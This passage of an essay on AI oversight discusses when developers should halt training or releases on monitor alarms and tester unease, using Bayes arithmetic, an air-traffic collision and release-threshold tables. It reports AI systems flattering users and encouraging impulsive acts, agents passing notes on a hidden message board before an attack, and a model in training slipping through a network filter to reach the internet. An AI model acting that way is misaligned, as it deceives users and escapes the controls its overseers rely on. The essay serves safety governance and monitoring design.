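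$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

Someone who investigates these alarms will find nothing wrong about 17 times in 20. The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a case is bad from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, and when there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Washington's controllers had an alarm of about this quality. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts in air traffic control are nuisances. In the half-hour before the collision, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. When it sounded for the helicopter and the airliner, he reacted within about six seconds. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but the crew missed most of the instruction because someone in the helicopter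 had pressed a radio switch. They replied that they had the airliner in sight, and he moved on to another aircraft. The alarm looked and sounded the same for every kind of conflict, so he could not tell from it how urgent this one was. The NTSB therefore recommended alerts that show severity.

How to respond to an alarm depends on what stopping would cost. If stopping costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* whenever the alarm is real, then it pays on average when

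$$0.154 \times L > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L > 6.5\,C$$

A developer should stop on an alarm that has a 15 per cent chance of being right if the possible harm is more than 6.5 times as bad as the delay. The possible harm easily justifies a day's delay for a model that might recommend lethal doses, but not a month's delay for a slightly verbose chatbot.

A second check makes the choice easier. A reviewer who is as accurate as the monitor, and whose errors are unrelated to the monitor's, would confirm 81 of the real alarms among the 585 and about 25 of the false ones, so about 77 per cent of the alarms she confirmed would be real. But requiring both checks to agree would miss 19 of the 100 bad cases, compared with 10 for the monitor alone. A short pause while she works is a sensible compromise, because it causes little disruption and keeps the faulty scores out of training.

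### How good scores outweighed the testers' unease

OpenAI had a vaguer warning before it released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It describes the decision unusually frankly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

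The new model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it, although some of its researchers were studying related behaviour. The company had to weigh the scores and the users' reaction against the testers' impression, and it went with the users' reaction.

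The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, and encouraging anger and impulsive acts. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave the users' reaction too much weight. It judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of vote, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or only more pleasing. The testers' impression was vague, but it was not based on anything the training had rewarded.

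OpenAI has since committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It says it will do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users look good. It also added tests for flattery and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. The commitment to act on impressions is the most useful of these changes, because a test for flattery will not catch the next unforeseen fault. But the company did not say how uneasy testers must be to block a release. It also did not say how often they had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms the policy would produce.

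A rule for this can be quite simple. Suppose six testers each try the new model and the old one without labels, and record whether they would release the new one before they see any scores or talk to one another. Assume that a tester objects to a sound update 10 per cent of the time, and to a faulty one 50 per cent of the time:

| Objections needed to hold the release | Sound updates held | Faulty updates held |
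|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 47% | 98% |
| 2 of 6 | 11% | 89% |
| 3 of 6 | 2% | 66% |

With these figures, two objections look like a good threshold for an ordinary update, and one might be right for a model that gives medical advice. The calculation assumes that testers object independently, so they must write down their verdicts before they confer. After keeping records for a year or two, an organisation can replace the assumed rates with its own.

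The hold should have a definite end. The testers would describe the conversations that bothered them, and somebody would turn these into a new test or show them to an expert. Good results on the old tests would not be enough to lift the hold, particularly if training had optimised for anything those tests measure. If nobody finds a problem after a week's work, the release can go ahead, and the objection stays on record.

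### Thresholds, answers and the power to halt

A threshold works best if people choose it before they know the result. Once a release date is close and a score is slightly too low, somebody will find a reason why that score matters less than everyone had thought. For a grader that normally approves 10 per cent of bad outputs, a developer might adopt rules like these:

| False approval rate in a re-check of 200 bad outputs | What happens |
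|---|---|
| Below 15% | Training continues |
| 15 to 25% | Re-check a fresh sample within two days; a named manager answers in writing |
| Above 25%, or any approved answer that could have killed someone | Training stops using the grader's scores the same day |

With 200 bad outputs, chance alone can easily move a measured rate from 10 to 14 per cent, so setting the first limit lower would cause frequent false alarms.

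The threshold's wording matters as much as its number. OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities call for strong safeguards during development, as well as before release, if a model reaches a "Critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI reported early tests of a model called Astra, wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level of hacking ability, and tightened security before it had proof. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests showed that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for certainty, Astra would have spent the weeks between those tests under weaker controls.

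A company can also abandon a threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It argued that a pause by one developer does little good if less careful ones carry on. That is a serious argument against pausing the training of a whole model, but it hardly applies to a rule about a faulty grader, since a developer that stops using bad scores gets a better model. To avoid loosening a threshold for convenience, a developer could apply the looser one only to models whose training has not yet begun, and publish its reason for the change.

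Each warning also needs a named person who must answer it in writing by a fixed date. The Washington controllers would have benefited from this, because the FAA's managers faced no consequences for not answering. A written answer is not enough by itself. The FAA gave a reason for refusing to mark hotspots on the chart, but the reason concerned the meaning of a word and did not address the danger. The answer should therefore say whether the hazard is real, what the organisation will do about it, and what evidence would change a refusal. Copies should go to the person who raised the warning and to someone above the manager who wrote the answer.

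Someone who does not gain from a release should have the power to halt it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This leaves the decision with people who answer for revenue and deadlines. A stronger arrangement would let the head of safety halt a training run or a release for up to two weeks without anyone else's approval. Leadership could end the halt early only by giving the board written reasons. The head of safety's pay and bonus should not depend on release dates or sales.

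Formal independence does not guarantee action. The FAA set up a separate office in 2004 to oversee the safety of its air traffic control, yet Route 4 stayed in place. An official with the power to order a halt also needs the data, enough staff to study it, and practice at using that power. A developer can provide that practice by staging a false warning once or twice a year and timing how long the halt takes.

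### Stopping in 2026, and stopping too often

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, which gives some evidence of what stopping involves. Both pauses concerned models that got out of test environments rather than captured graders, but the decisions are similar.

OpenAI's first pause in development followed actual harm, the attack on Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause came late, since the company's AI agents had been leaving one another notes on a hidden message board for months before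 the attack (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI then set a rule that its monitors should aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is about a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which suits an alarm that is usually false but occasionally very important. Its weakness is that the people who decide include research staff, who want the run to continue.

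The second pause followed a near miss. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

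This was a good reason to stop, however little damage the model had done, because the safety argument rested on an assumption that had proved false. Evaluators could use the same trigger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes that developers should have a documented safety argument before they continue any major reinforcement-learning run. If that document stated that the grader's false approval rate was below 10 per cent on the model's current outputs, a re-check that found 30 per cent would stop the run, even if no one had found a harmful answer.

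The stop in September also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's kill switch, which failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI had a system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system also cuts off the most capable research models if it breaks down. Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which outsiders have had little chance to check.

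OpenAI writes that the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that stops often may also fall behind its rivals. Anthropic told Axios in August that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, though less than three weeks earlier it had disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations.

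Frequent stops can also make the next real warning less likely to succeed. After several false alarms, engineers may route work around the monitor, managers may raise the threshold, and people with doubts may keep quiet to avoid being blamed for another lost week. This is a good argument against halting everything on every alarm, but a weaker one against halting at all.

Much of the loss from a halt depends on how much work it interrupts. Fortune (2026) describes a system at Anthropic that ends a single task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment and then alerts a person. If a grader is suspect, a developer can set aside only the tasks that need it and keep training the model on tasks that a program can check. The developer can also save a copy of the model when it halts training. If the alarm proves false, the developer loses time but can resume training from that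 copy without losing any work.

An organisation cannot catch real problems without some unnecessary halts. If it halted on every alert from the alarm described above, it would stop between five and six times without cause for each justified halt. A manager who judged the head of safety by the share of halts that proved justified would therefore punish good decisions. A fairer review would ask whether each halt followed the agreed rule, how quickly it ended, and whether the question could have been settled with less disruption. If a year passes without a halt while re-checks and planted items keep finding faults, then probably either the threshold is too high or the person with the power to halt is afraid to use it.
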